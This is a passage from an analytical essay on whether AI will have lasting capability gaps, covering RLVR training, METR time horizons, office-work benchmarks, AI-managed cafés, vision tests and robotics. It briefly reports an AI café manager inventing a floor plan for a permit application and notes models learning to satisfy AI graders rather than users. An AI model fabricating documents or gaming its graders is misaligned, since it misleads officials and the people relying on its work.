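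Results on the earlier ARC tests suggest that bigger pre-training runs alone were not enough for models to do well. According to the foundation's paper, models that answer without a chain of reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, and scores rose only after developers taught models to reason before answering. Effective compute includes that training but not the extra computation models use during each answer.

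Developers may also have trained their models on similar games. The foundation believes this happened, intentionally or not, with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. When it tested Gemini 3, the model used the tests' colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although the instructions never mentioned the code or the name of the test. Nobody has published comparable evidence about Astra and ARC-AGI-3. But a developer could have generated thousands of practice games in the five months after the release, and the real ones would be less unfamiliar to a model trained on them than to a person.

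*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that low scores on ARC-AGI-3 reflect poor perception rather than poor planning, because a model receives each picture as a grid of numbers. The foundation disagrees, and cites the game that Opus 4.6 played almost perfectly once it had a suitable harness. Both could be right about different systems. The competition entries run offline on a single graphics chip for at most nine hours, and a small model under those limits may well fail to recognize what the grid shows. Astra evidently could recognize it, since it scored 96.7% with its reasoning switched off.

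## Long tasks and work that is hard to check

Developers are much better at training models for short tasks with clear outcomes than for long tasks whose results are hard to judge, mainly because reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs an automatic check. An ARC-AGI-3 game, for example, usually takes a few minutes and ends in a clear win. A marketing plan takes weeks to write and months to show results, and even then the people who paid for it may disagree about whether it worked.

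### How RLVR works

Developers start with a pre-trained model and a large collection of problems whose solutions a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or coding problems with tests. The model makes many attempts at each problem, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. Training then changes the weights to make the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed attempts less likely. The updated model tries again, and the cycle repeats thousands of times.

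In a common version, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced in 2024, the training program compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If attempt i earns a reward rᵢ of 1 for passing or 0 for failing, the strength of the push towards or away from it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where r̄ is the average reward for that problem and s is the standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, each success gets +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all 16 fail, there is nothing to reinforce and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will fail all 16 about 98% of the time, so RLVR works best on problems that the model can already solve now and then.

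Reinforcement learning is harder on long tasks because a single pass or fail after ten hours of work gives little information about which of several hundred decisions was responsible. Ord estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each operation as next-word prediction does.

Software suffers less from this problem because tests can also reward partial progress. In the July 2026 podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin says that the density of such feedback seems to be the best single predictor of where AI improves fastest. Developers also have commercial reasons to concentrate on code, since programmers are expensive and AI companies want to automate their own research. A chief executive, by contrast, has to decide what deserves her attention, waits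 months or years to see the effects of her choices, and may never find out whether another choice would have been better. Developers can't run her strategy many times in the same market and reinforce the runs that worked.

Developers can replace the checking program with an AI model that grades work against a list of criteria. This extends the method to reports and essays, but the model being trained learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly, and it is not trained on qualities the grader overlooks. Many tasks are also specific to one workplace, like the in-house software discussed earlier. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives the example of recognising a type of immune cell in slides prepared by one laboratory's own method.

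### Anthropic and Ord on the shape of the curve

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claimed that every capability the company can measure has so far followed the same curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks. Toby Ord disagrees and expects work that is hard to check to follow a different curve, with a lower plateau. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he lists the assumption that capabilities arrive together as a common forecasting mistake.

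AI systems have made clear progress on work that is easy to check. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

Anthropic's most striking figure for less checkable work is Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks its staff give it, which rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. But another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and the mix of tasks may have changed. Open-ended tasks can also be easy to check. In Anthropic's own example, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the fault to one obscure setting within two hours. Nobody told Claude where to look, but it was easy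 to tell when the fault was gone. The rise in the success rate may therefore partly reflect progress on checkable work.

Another of Anthropic's experiments comes closer to testing judgement. The company took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With 129 cases, either figure could be off by about 8 percentage points by chance.

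Wiblin objects that it is easy to beat people at moments chosen because they went wrong. Anthropic ran the same comparison on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the models won only about 20%. The two results together allow a rough calculation. If a fraction f of a researcher's decisions are of the flawed kind, Claude's overall success rate is

$$0.64f + 0.20(1-f)$$

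which reaches 50% only when f is about 0.68. Claude would therefore choose better than these researchers overall only if they took a wrong turn at more than two-thirds of their decisions. The 20% figure covers several models together, so it doesn't show whether they are improving on the harder comparison.

Anthropic admits that AI still has large gaps in its ability to choose goals, and that it is unclear whether today's training methods can close them. It suspects that research taste will turn out like explaining jokes, which AI failed at first but later learned. The comparison is encouraging, but the internet has many explanations of jokes and few records of why a good researcher dropped a project.

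Ord gave his reasons in a July 2026 interview with Wiblin. Mathematics contains infinitely many true statements, and he doubts that AI can tell which ones are worth proving. He also says it can't create a new theory, as Claude Shannon did when he invented information theory and made it possible to ask how much information a noisy channel can carry. He compares a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre to an extraordinarily bright graduate, who would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but not ready to run Apple. He thinks reaching senior level could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Copies of the system could pool their experience, but they couldn't learn from events that haven't happened yet.

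The comparison with a graduate is a better argument for delay than for a plateau, because graduates do become senior managers. AI would plateau only if it stopped learning from experience at some point or never started, which is again the problem of continual learning. Ord's tentative doubts about mathematical taste do suggest a plateau.

Anthropic's experiment also suggests a way developers might train judgement. A judge that knows how a session ended can score the decisions made earlier in it, and those scores could serve as rewards. The training would be only as good as the judge's scores, and it would be very slow for decisions whose results take years to appear. But AI companies now record an enormous number of shorter projects, which could be scored this way.

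### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning levels off even on mathematics, where checks are cheap and reliable, it is unlikely to do better on strategy. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time measuring how a model's pass rate grows with reinforcement learning compute C. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

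$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the pass rate before training, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. Suppose a model's pass rate starts at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, B is 1 and C_mid is 1,000 hours. The pass rate reaches 40% after 1,000 hours and 56% after 10,000. Another 90,000 hours raise it only to 59.6%.

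The curve predicted the later part of a 100,000-hour run from its earlier part, so it is a useful description of a single training recipe. But some changes to the recipe raised the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from about 52% to 61%, and a larger model or longer chains of reasoning raised it too. Other changes affected only how quickly the model approached the ceiling. The ceiling is therefore good evidence that more of the same training will stop improving the model. The step-by-step claim requires that reinforcement learning stop producing improvements even as developers refine the recipe and start from better models, and the ceiling is poor evidence for that.

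In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) tested whether RLVR gives a model any new ability. They let models try each problem a set number of times and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. Models trained by RLVR solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when given many attempts, often hundreds.

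Training can make a model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve while narrowing the range of things it tries. Suppose a base model solves one problem 5% of the time and another 1% of the time, and training raises the first rate to 60% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 30% and the base model 3%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model can still solve only the first.

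Later work weakens this conclusion without overturning it. Wen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. When they also required sound reasoning, the trained models outperformed their base models on several mathematics tests, regardless of the number of attempts allowed. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The model learned to solve some problems that its base model never solved in any number of attempts, and it improved most where the base model had been weakest.

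Yue and colleagues' distinction may matter less than it seems for the question of lasting gaps. An employer can't use a skill that appears once in 500 attempts if nobody can recognise the good attempt. If training makes the skill appear in half of attempts, it is a new ability for her. But RLVR can do this only if the checker identifies the good attempt during training. Without a checker, any good judgement the base model occasionally shows remains rare and hard to tell apart from the failures.

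Ord argues that the real limit is the cost of compute. From OpenAI's charts for its first reasoning models, he estimates that raising a score on a school mathematics contest from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more inference compute or 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. He combines this with earlier estimates that 1,000 times more inference compute improves a model about as much as 100 times more pre-training compute. He concludes that a gain as large as that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

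Early increases in reinforcement learning were cheap because it began at roughly 1% of the training cost. A tenfold increase raised the total only from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected another jump or two in reasoning ability before the cheap gains ended. After that, he expected further progress to rely mostly on letting models think longer.

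Ord's estimate assumes that the training recipe stays as it was in 2024 and 2025, and it rests mainly on one mathematics contest. Khatri and colleagues showed that recipes differ in both their efficiency and the level at which their performance plateaus, and improvements of either kind count towards effective compute. Developers have also gone back to pre-training. Wiblin reports a rumour that Mythos has about five times as many parameters as Anthropic's earlier Opus models. He finds no slowdown in overall AI progress up to July 2026, and concludes that longer thinking had contributed less to it than people believed. Ord's arithmetic is still a good reason to doubt that reinforcement learning alone could close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

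### METR's time horizons

The best-known measure of AI's progress on long tasks comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person t minutes, the model's chance of success is roughly

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

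where h is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. These imply a β of about 0.58, which makes the success curve so flat that the model should complete about 72% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour ones. On the same curve, its 95% horizon is about two minutes. The choice of threshold can change which model is ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon than Opus 4.5, at 2 hours 42 minutes, but a slightly longer 80% horizon, at 32 minutes.

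A 50% success rate is an average across tasks. Wiblin gives METR's rule of thumb that, among tasks at a model's 50% horizon, the model always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes, so an employer who wants to do without people still has to deal with the ones it never completes.

According to Anthropic, the 50% horizon has lately doubled about every four months, and the trend looks the same at 80%. At that rate, the 80% horizon takes about 14 months to grow from 27 minutes to 4 hours 49 minutes. So demanding higher reliability delays when AI can take over a task of a given length, but it doesn't create a lasting gap as long as the trend holds.

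METR's recent time-horizon estimates are unreliable because it has too few long tasks. When a model solves nearly all the tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest ones, and one more success can move it by hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 already ran from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

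The human times may also be too long. METR's testers are new to each codebase, and Wiblin thinks an employee who knew it well might sometimes finish in a tenth of the time. The larger limitation is that the tasks are clearly specified and their results are fairly easy to score, so a horizon of 16 hours on them doesn't mean a model can do two days of a manager's work.

### Tests on realistic work

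*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is meant to measure how well AI systems complete whole projects. It contains 240 projects in fields including game development, architecture, product design and data analysis, mostly collected from freelancers who supplied the client's brief, the input files and the finished work. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. Trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

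When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Later models have done better, and the review of Claude Fable 5.2 mentioned earlier reports a large gain. A second freelancer would probably fail some of these comparisons too, so matching human performance may not require a score of 100%. But the index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or waiting for results, such as improving a website's search ranking, and much hard-to-check work involves one or the other.

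Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists for each project, but found that they often weren't enough because work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. This is direct evidence of the problem with training on checklists.

Google DeepMind's newer benchmark relies on checklists. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) asked professionals in 83 occupations to write 200 tasks that combine several files, such as blueprints, medical scans and spreadsheets. One task is to rank a city's council buildings by how well their roofs suit solar panels and write a report with maps. An AI grader marks the work on each task against about 71 criteria. The headline score counts only "climb" criteria, which at least one of four earlier models did not pass reliably.

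| Model | Climb criteria | All criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 56.6% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54.3% | 71.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.0% | 71.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.2% | 69.3% |

The headline scores are low partly because of how the criteria were selected. But a score of 73% across all the criteria still means that a typical piece of work misses more than a quarter of the requirements by weight, and few clients would accept that without corrections. Fable 5.2 took 83 minutes and cost about $35 per task, so it might still be worthwhile to have a person correct its work.

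Yet *MKA* reports no score for people working under the same conditions, so it can't show how far AI is from human level. It also tests taste and strategy very little. Its criteria are mostly matters of fact, such as a calculated value or a required field, and when three experts graded the same work, all three agreed on 99.7% of them. Many tasks depend on reading drawings and photographs, so poor vision may explain part of the shortfall. The benchmark shows that AI still makes many errors in professional work even when an expert can write down exactly what counts as correct.

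Wiblin describes several other tests, up to July 2026, that range from narrow office tasks to real businesses:

| Test | Starting point | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval: well-defined office tasks from 44 occupations | In September 2025, the best models beat professionals about 40% of the time | Graders prefer the professional's answer to Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
| Vending-Bench 2: a simulated vending-machine business | Models finished with about $1,000 a year earlier | About $10,000, against an estimated $60,000 or more for a good human player |
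| AA-Briefcase: a month's work in areas such as product management | Launched in mid-2026 | Fable 5 completes everything in a task about 3% of the time |
| A real café in Stockholm with an AI manager | $18,000 in the bank | $2,000 after two months |

The GDPval results differ greatly from the other evidence, though AI graded the recent GDPval results and people graded the first ones. The AI managing the Swedish café got through the country's bureaucracy and hired two baristas, but it also invented a floor plan for a permit application and ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook. A San Francisco shop with an AI manager lost $30,000 in about three months, mostly to rent. The manager's main weakness was that it gave almost no thought to long-term strategy. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so losing money doesn't prove that AI managers are worse, but an experienced human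 manager probably wouldn't have ordered the eggs.

The same divide appears in research work. In an experiment Anthropic reported in April 2026, Claude agents studied whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the agents designed every experiment. The score measured how much they closed the gap between the performance of the weak supervisor and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, although the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

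In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished research projects, with no such score to improve. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the projects' original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach. But the difference between these experiments is what one would expect if AI is much better at improving a score than at deciding what counts as a good result.

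### Reviews of GPT-6.2 Astra

Reactions to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 suggest that a single model can be much better at one of the two kinds of skill than at the other. Mowshowitz, who collected the reactions on his blog, thezvi, describes Astra as very intelligent and very unwise. He says it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted, a weakness he had thought AI was past. The company Every tried Astra on its ordinary work with a team of 30, and nobody who tested it switched to it. The testers found its writing worse than before and said it stopped too early when building software from start to finish. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that the company still had work to do to make its models pleasant to work with.

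Users with hard technical problems were much happier with Astra. One said that it finished a mathematics project he had spent two months on with Claude Opus 5.5. Another thought it was as intelligent as the leading Claude models but had worse judgement. Astra matches Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's general index, so the complaints are about something the index mostly doesn't measure.

The complaints are anecdotes from people who chose to comment, many of whom were used to a competitor's model. Mowshowitz also reports that Astra leads TasteVal, a benchmark for research taste, though Gwern sees serious problems with that test. The complaints still fit one of the risks of training with AI graders, since Mowshowitz finds Astra very good at producing what such a grader would reward. If he is right, more training of this kind could make a model better at tests but worse at understanding its users.

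### Whether the gap is shrinking

AI is also improving at work that is hard to check. Wiblin says it has gone from catastrophic failure to "mere failure" on messy tasks. But he knows of no evaluation that can show whether the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work is growing or shrinking, because there is no common unit for measuring both.

On Vending-Bench 2, when models will overtake humans depends on whether their earnings grow by a constant factor or a constant amount. Models went from earning about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year. If their earnings keep growing tenfold a year, they will pass the estimated human earnings of $60,000 about nine months later. If they gain another $9,000 each year, it will take more than five years. Fable 5.2's poor result in November doesn't fit tenfold growth, although its caution about possible traps may have reduced its earnings. Some models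 also earn less because their developers have trained them not to cheat suppliers and customers.

AI is probably getting closer to people at hard-to-check work, but more slowly than it did at checkable work. On GDPval, it went from losing most comparisons with professionals to winning nearly all of them in under a year. It has made no similar jump in running a business or choosing research questions, where developers' most effective training method helps less. Nobody can say with confidence how much slower the progress is.

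Ord's lower plateau remains a prediction, since the ceilings that Khatri and colleagues fitted come from mathematics, the subject that suits RLVR best. Anthropic's single curve is no better established, since its clearest gains come from tasks whose goals people supplied. Wiblin would change his mind if the AI-run shops began to make a profit while competing with human managers. That result would be hard to dismiss, because a café's profit depends on its customers rather than on answers a developer has written.

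## Vision, movement and the physical world

The AI manager of the Stockholm café had to hire baristas because it couldn't make coffee itself. Most people can learn to make coffee in a day, but very few could speed up an AI training program 52-fold, as Claude did. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in *Mind Children* (1988), where he wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox. *KidVis* (2026) compares 20 models with six- and seven-year-olds on simple visual tasks and finds that the paradox still holds for vision.

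### Why easy things might be hard for machines

Moravec's explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made them extremely good at it, while abstract reasoning is so recent that people are probably still rather bad at it. A machine that has to learn both from nothing should therefore overtake people at algebra long before it overtakes them at catching a ball, because the human standard in algebra is much lower. On this argument, the oldest skills will need the most compute, since a machine has to learn in training what animals inherit, but the gap need not be permanent.

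The rival explanation is that developers lack the right data. The internet holds trillions of words but hardly any record of what fingers feel as they turn a key. A robot can gather such a record only in real time, which limits it to 24 hours of experience a day, as *Simulation and Human Mocap*, a primer on robot learning, points out. If data is the problem, training bigger models on more text won't help robots much. But AI should improve quickly at any physical skill for which somebody finds a cheap source of data, however old the skill is. (LeCun would add that more data won't be enough without a different architecture.)

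### Puzzles that young children can solve

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests vision with as little language as possible. Its 388 questions include following a tangled line, counting the blocks in a stack when some are hidden, and choosing the piece that fits a hole. Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, averaged 94.1%. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, while GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2%.

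Twenty children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school, took a 20-question version. Most of the leading models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but was about 20 percentage points, or four questions, behind the six-year-olds.

The lowest scores are hard to interpret. About a third of the full set is multiple choice, so a model that guessed on those questions and got everything else wrong would score about 9% if each had four options. Claude wasn't far above that. The same problem affects the comparison of model sizes. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family, scores were 14.6% at 4 billion parameters, 13.1% at 8 billion, 17.4% at 32 billion and 22.2% at 235 billion. Chen and colleagues conclude that progress may require new architectures or training methods as well as larger models. They may be right, but all four models are near the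 bottom of the range, where scores are weak evidence of what more scale would do.

Comparing developers is more informative. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month, and Claude was at least as good at software, yet Gemini scored three and a half times as high on this test. So general ability didn't guarantee good vision. Google had presumably put more into image data or the part of the model that processes images, which suggests that other developers could do the same.

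Another explanation, from Chen and colleagues, is that models lose details when they turn a picture into words. In one question, tangled lines connect three pieces of rubbish to three bins. Gemini described each line's path in words and mixed up two lines where they crossed. If putting the picture into words were the whole problem, drawing the answer should help. The researchers gave 280 of the questions to image generators, which could mark the solution on the picture. The best scored 18.3%, and none solved a maze. The comparison is rough because these were different models, but it doesn't support the idea that putting pictures into words is the main obstacle.

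All these models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 60% in six months, so the January results for basic vision are weak evidence about December's models.

### Using a computer by sight

An AI that does office work also has to read a screen and click in the right place. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared this with other skills by estimating 50% time horizons from existing benchmarks. In early 2025, horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, mathematics and science questions, but they were growing about as fast. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so if horizons double every four months, computer use was a little under two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months,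 and at that rate a 50-fold gain would take more than nine years.

The estimate for computer use is rough because it relies heavily on one benchmark, OSWorld. METR had only overall scores for that benchmark and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The OSWorld paper also attributed 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so the short horizon may have reflected poor aim more than poor understanding.

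On short tasks, this weakness has mostly gone. People completed 72% of the original OSWorld tasks, which typically take about two minutes, and by mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.8 was completing 83.5% of a corrected version. Models still misclick. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) splits more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals to see where agents go wrong, and lists click errors among the causes. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on OSWorld.

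*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has much longer tasks. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an old report, and an email that changes the claim arrives partway through. The tasks have an average of about 27 checkpoints. Full completion counts only tasks in which the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. An agent could get a partial score of 50% by finishing half the tasks or by leaving all of them half done, and an employer would much prefer the first.

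The tracking site Steel.dev collects both scores:

| Model | Who ran the test | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The benchmark's creators, June 2026 | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |

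Full completion has clearly risen since June, but the size of the increase is only approximate because a version released in August changed some tasks and the grading. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task, but this is a partial score on a subset of the tasks and isn't comparable with the full-completion figures.

Poor vision explains only some of the failures. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents usually perform each action well but lose track of instructions, miss new messages, guess when they should ask the user, and don't check their work. On the 45 tasks that need visual and spatial precision, such as rebuilding a part in design software, GPT-5.5 had a partial score of 51.2%, slightly above its overall 49.5%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.9% on them, about five points below its overall result. Task length mattered more, and none of the models whose results were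 broken down by length fully completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

Models can also do some computer tasks without using the screen. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to other software, and it did worse when an important instruction appeared only on the screen. Computer use is therefore a fairly good example of a visual gap that shrank quickly. The remaining weakness is mostly with long tasks, which a better camera or more image data wouldn't fix.

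### What word ratings show about movement

Some researchers test whether having no body affects how models use words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 language models a questionnaire that people had already answered. It asks for a rating from 1 to 7 of how strongly each of 751 nouns relates to each of 14 kinds of experience, such as colour, touch, emotion and movement. The researchers correlated each model's ratings with the average human ratings.

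Agreement about the senses improved greatly with size. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the correlation rose from −0.09 at 4 billion parameters to 0.33 at 12 billion and 0.70 at 27 billion. Agreement about movement showed no such trend, with correlations of 0.49, 0.69 and 0.61 for the same models. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the movement correlation fell slightly, from 0.53 at 8 billion parameters to 0.50 at 70 billion. For Google's far more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlations were 0.88 for the senses but only 0.12 for movement.

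This is very weak evidence about physical skill. The movement score comes from a single question about each noun, and how someone answers it has no bearing on how well they move. If the score did measure physical ability, the smallest Gemma model would be much better at moving than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is hard to believe. The sensory scores aren't reassuring either, because a model can learn from text that people associate lemons with taste.

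In another experiment, models listed whatever came to mind for abstract nouns such as "justice". No model's answers correlated above 0.37 with people's, while the answers of two groups of people correlated at about 0.97. Larger models did no better. The models produced more word associations and fewer feelings than people did. Chlapanis and colleagues doubt that more text will change this. They may be right, but having different associations from people isn't the same as being worse at a task, so this is not a capability gap.

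### Robots in familiar and unfamiliar places

The clearest evidence about physical skill comes from robots, but most industrial robots follow a script or a human operator, so Epoch AI excludes them from its 2026 report on autonomous robots. Autonomous robots increasingly use a language model to decide what to do and other software to move the joints. The robot maker Figure, for example, has connected OpenAI's models to its robots for this purpose.

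The best-known robot demonstrations of 2026 show speed and endurance. The blog post *Three Humanoid Robots Just Quietly Cracked Their Records* (Quimby, 2026) reports that Figure ran an autonomous package-sorting demonstration for more than 30 hours in May, handling over 38,000 packages, or about one every three seconds. In April, a humanoid robot called Lightning ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human world record. But the sorting task was repetitive, and the race didn't require handling objects.

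Artificial Analysis released a test on 25 November that used less familiar conditions. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes how nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands, while separate software kept it balanced. Each model practised each of ten household and industrial tasks five times, then was tested in scenes with a different layout and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 out of 100, including partial credit, and completed 61 of its 100 attempts.

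All nine models steered the robot around a warehouse without mistakes, but none put any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed five dishes in total. When the robot got a box onto a shelf, it did so by squeezing the box between its palms instead of gripping it. A person operating the same hands by remote control might also drop dishes, so some of the difficulty may be due to the robot.

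However, the scores are rising fast. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, and it scored 46.1. Its successor came out on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), so OpenAI gained 25 points in under three months. Both are general models, although OpenAI may have trained them on similar simulations.

Better control software can matter as much as a better model. In a separate experiment, a group called Robocurve had Astra use real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. After Robocurve let it change the arms' speed and send several commands at once, it succeeded in all 10 and the median fell to 4 minutes, though a person needs only a few seconds.

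Backlist's *Anthropic’s Project Fetch* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, programmed a robot dog about 20 times faster than the best human team had a year earlier with help from an older Claude, but the dog still didn't fetch the ball.

### Scaling laws for robots

Robots can also learn movements directly from demonstrations. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and trained robot arms to copy them. Performance in new places with new objects improved roughly as a power law in the number of different places and objects used in training. More demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. For two tasks, four people collected enough varied data in one afternoon to train robots that succeeded about 90% of the time.

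This law about new places is encouraging for anyone who wants a robot to do one known job in many homes, but it doesn't cover new tasks, and a household has hundreds. Rankings of more general robot software don't yet fill that gap in the evidence. In RoboArena, volunteers compare two control programs at a time, and It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered but often didn't complete their assigned comparisons. The organisers now mark programs that have had too few trials.

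### Missing data or the wrong method

Running is far older than the human hand, yet robots now run better than they grasp. The evolutionary explanation predicts the reverse, whereas the data explanation fits quite well. A simulator can reproduce a foot striking hard ground fairly accurately, so robots can easily practise running millions of times. Wet plates and crumpled shirts are much harder to simulate. Human hands may be exceptional, which would set a higher standard for grasping than for running, but then the age of a skill would no longer predict how hard it is for a machine.

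A lack of data is only a partial explanation, because how much data is enough depends on the learner. Eleven robots running day and night would collect more hours of experience in a year than a person has by age 16. A language model's 10 trillion tokens, at Patel's rate of 2,000 an hour, correspond to 5 billion hours, which about 570,000 robots could collect in a year. The comparison is rough, since an hour of robot experience isn't really equivalent to 2,000 tokens. But developers could easily give a robot as many hours as a teenager has had, and nobody expects that to be enough with present methods. The lack of data and the limits of the method are therefore largely the same problem, poor sample efficiency.

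Compute can supply some of the missing hours of practice. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes how Nvidia's GR00T project does this. A person wearing a headset guides a robot's hands through a task, and a simulator generates variations of the movement and discards those that fail. A neural network can then make the simulated scenes look real. A developer with more compute can produce more practice this way, so scaling should keep narrowing the gap with humans wherever the simulated physics is accurate.

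The scale-only claim is quite plausible for handling soft, wet or fragile things, because training bigger models on text doesn't give them experience of handling such things. The step-by-step claim is weaker, because simulators, control software and data collection methods are all improving in ordinary ways. But progress could be slow. If robot hands improved only as fast as Tesla's driving software did, a gap that takes two years to close in office software would take most of a decade to close in kitchen work.

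### Which jobs depend on sight and touch

Poor dexterity mostly limits AI in manual work, but vision also matters in many desk jobs. Architects check drawings, radiologists read scans, and insurers judge damage from photographs. In *OSWorld 2.0*, 42% of the tasks need visual and spatial precision, and 28% involve editing images, sound, video or 3D models. The tasks are based on real jobs, though they aren't a representative sample of office work. If the visual weaknesses reported in *BabyVision* persisted, people would need to check much of the work AI did on tasks like these.

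METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that benchmarks mostly don't test the skills they need. Part of a nurse's work is purely mental, such as deciding whether a patient is getting worse. The evidence is often a change in skin colour or breathing that nobody has written down, so an AI that only reads the notes would learn about it late. Cameras could help if models became good enough at noticing small differences.

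Mathematics and most software work hardly depend on these skills. Laboratory science does, since somebody has to handle the samples.

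## How likely lasting gaps are

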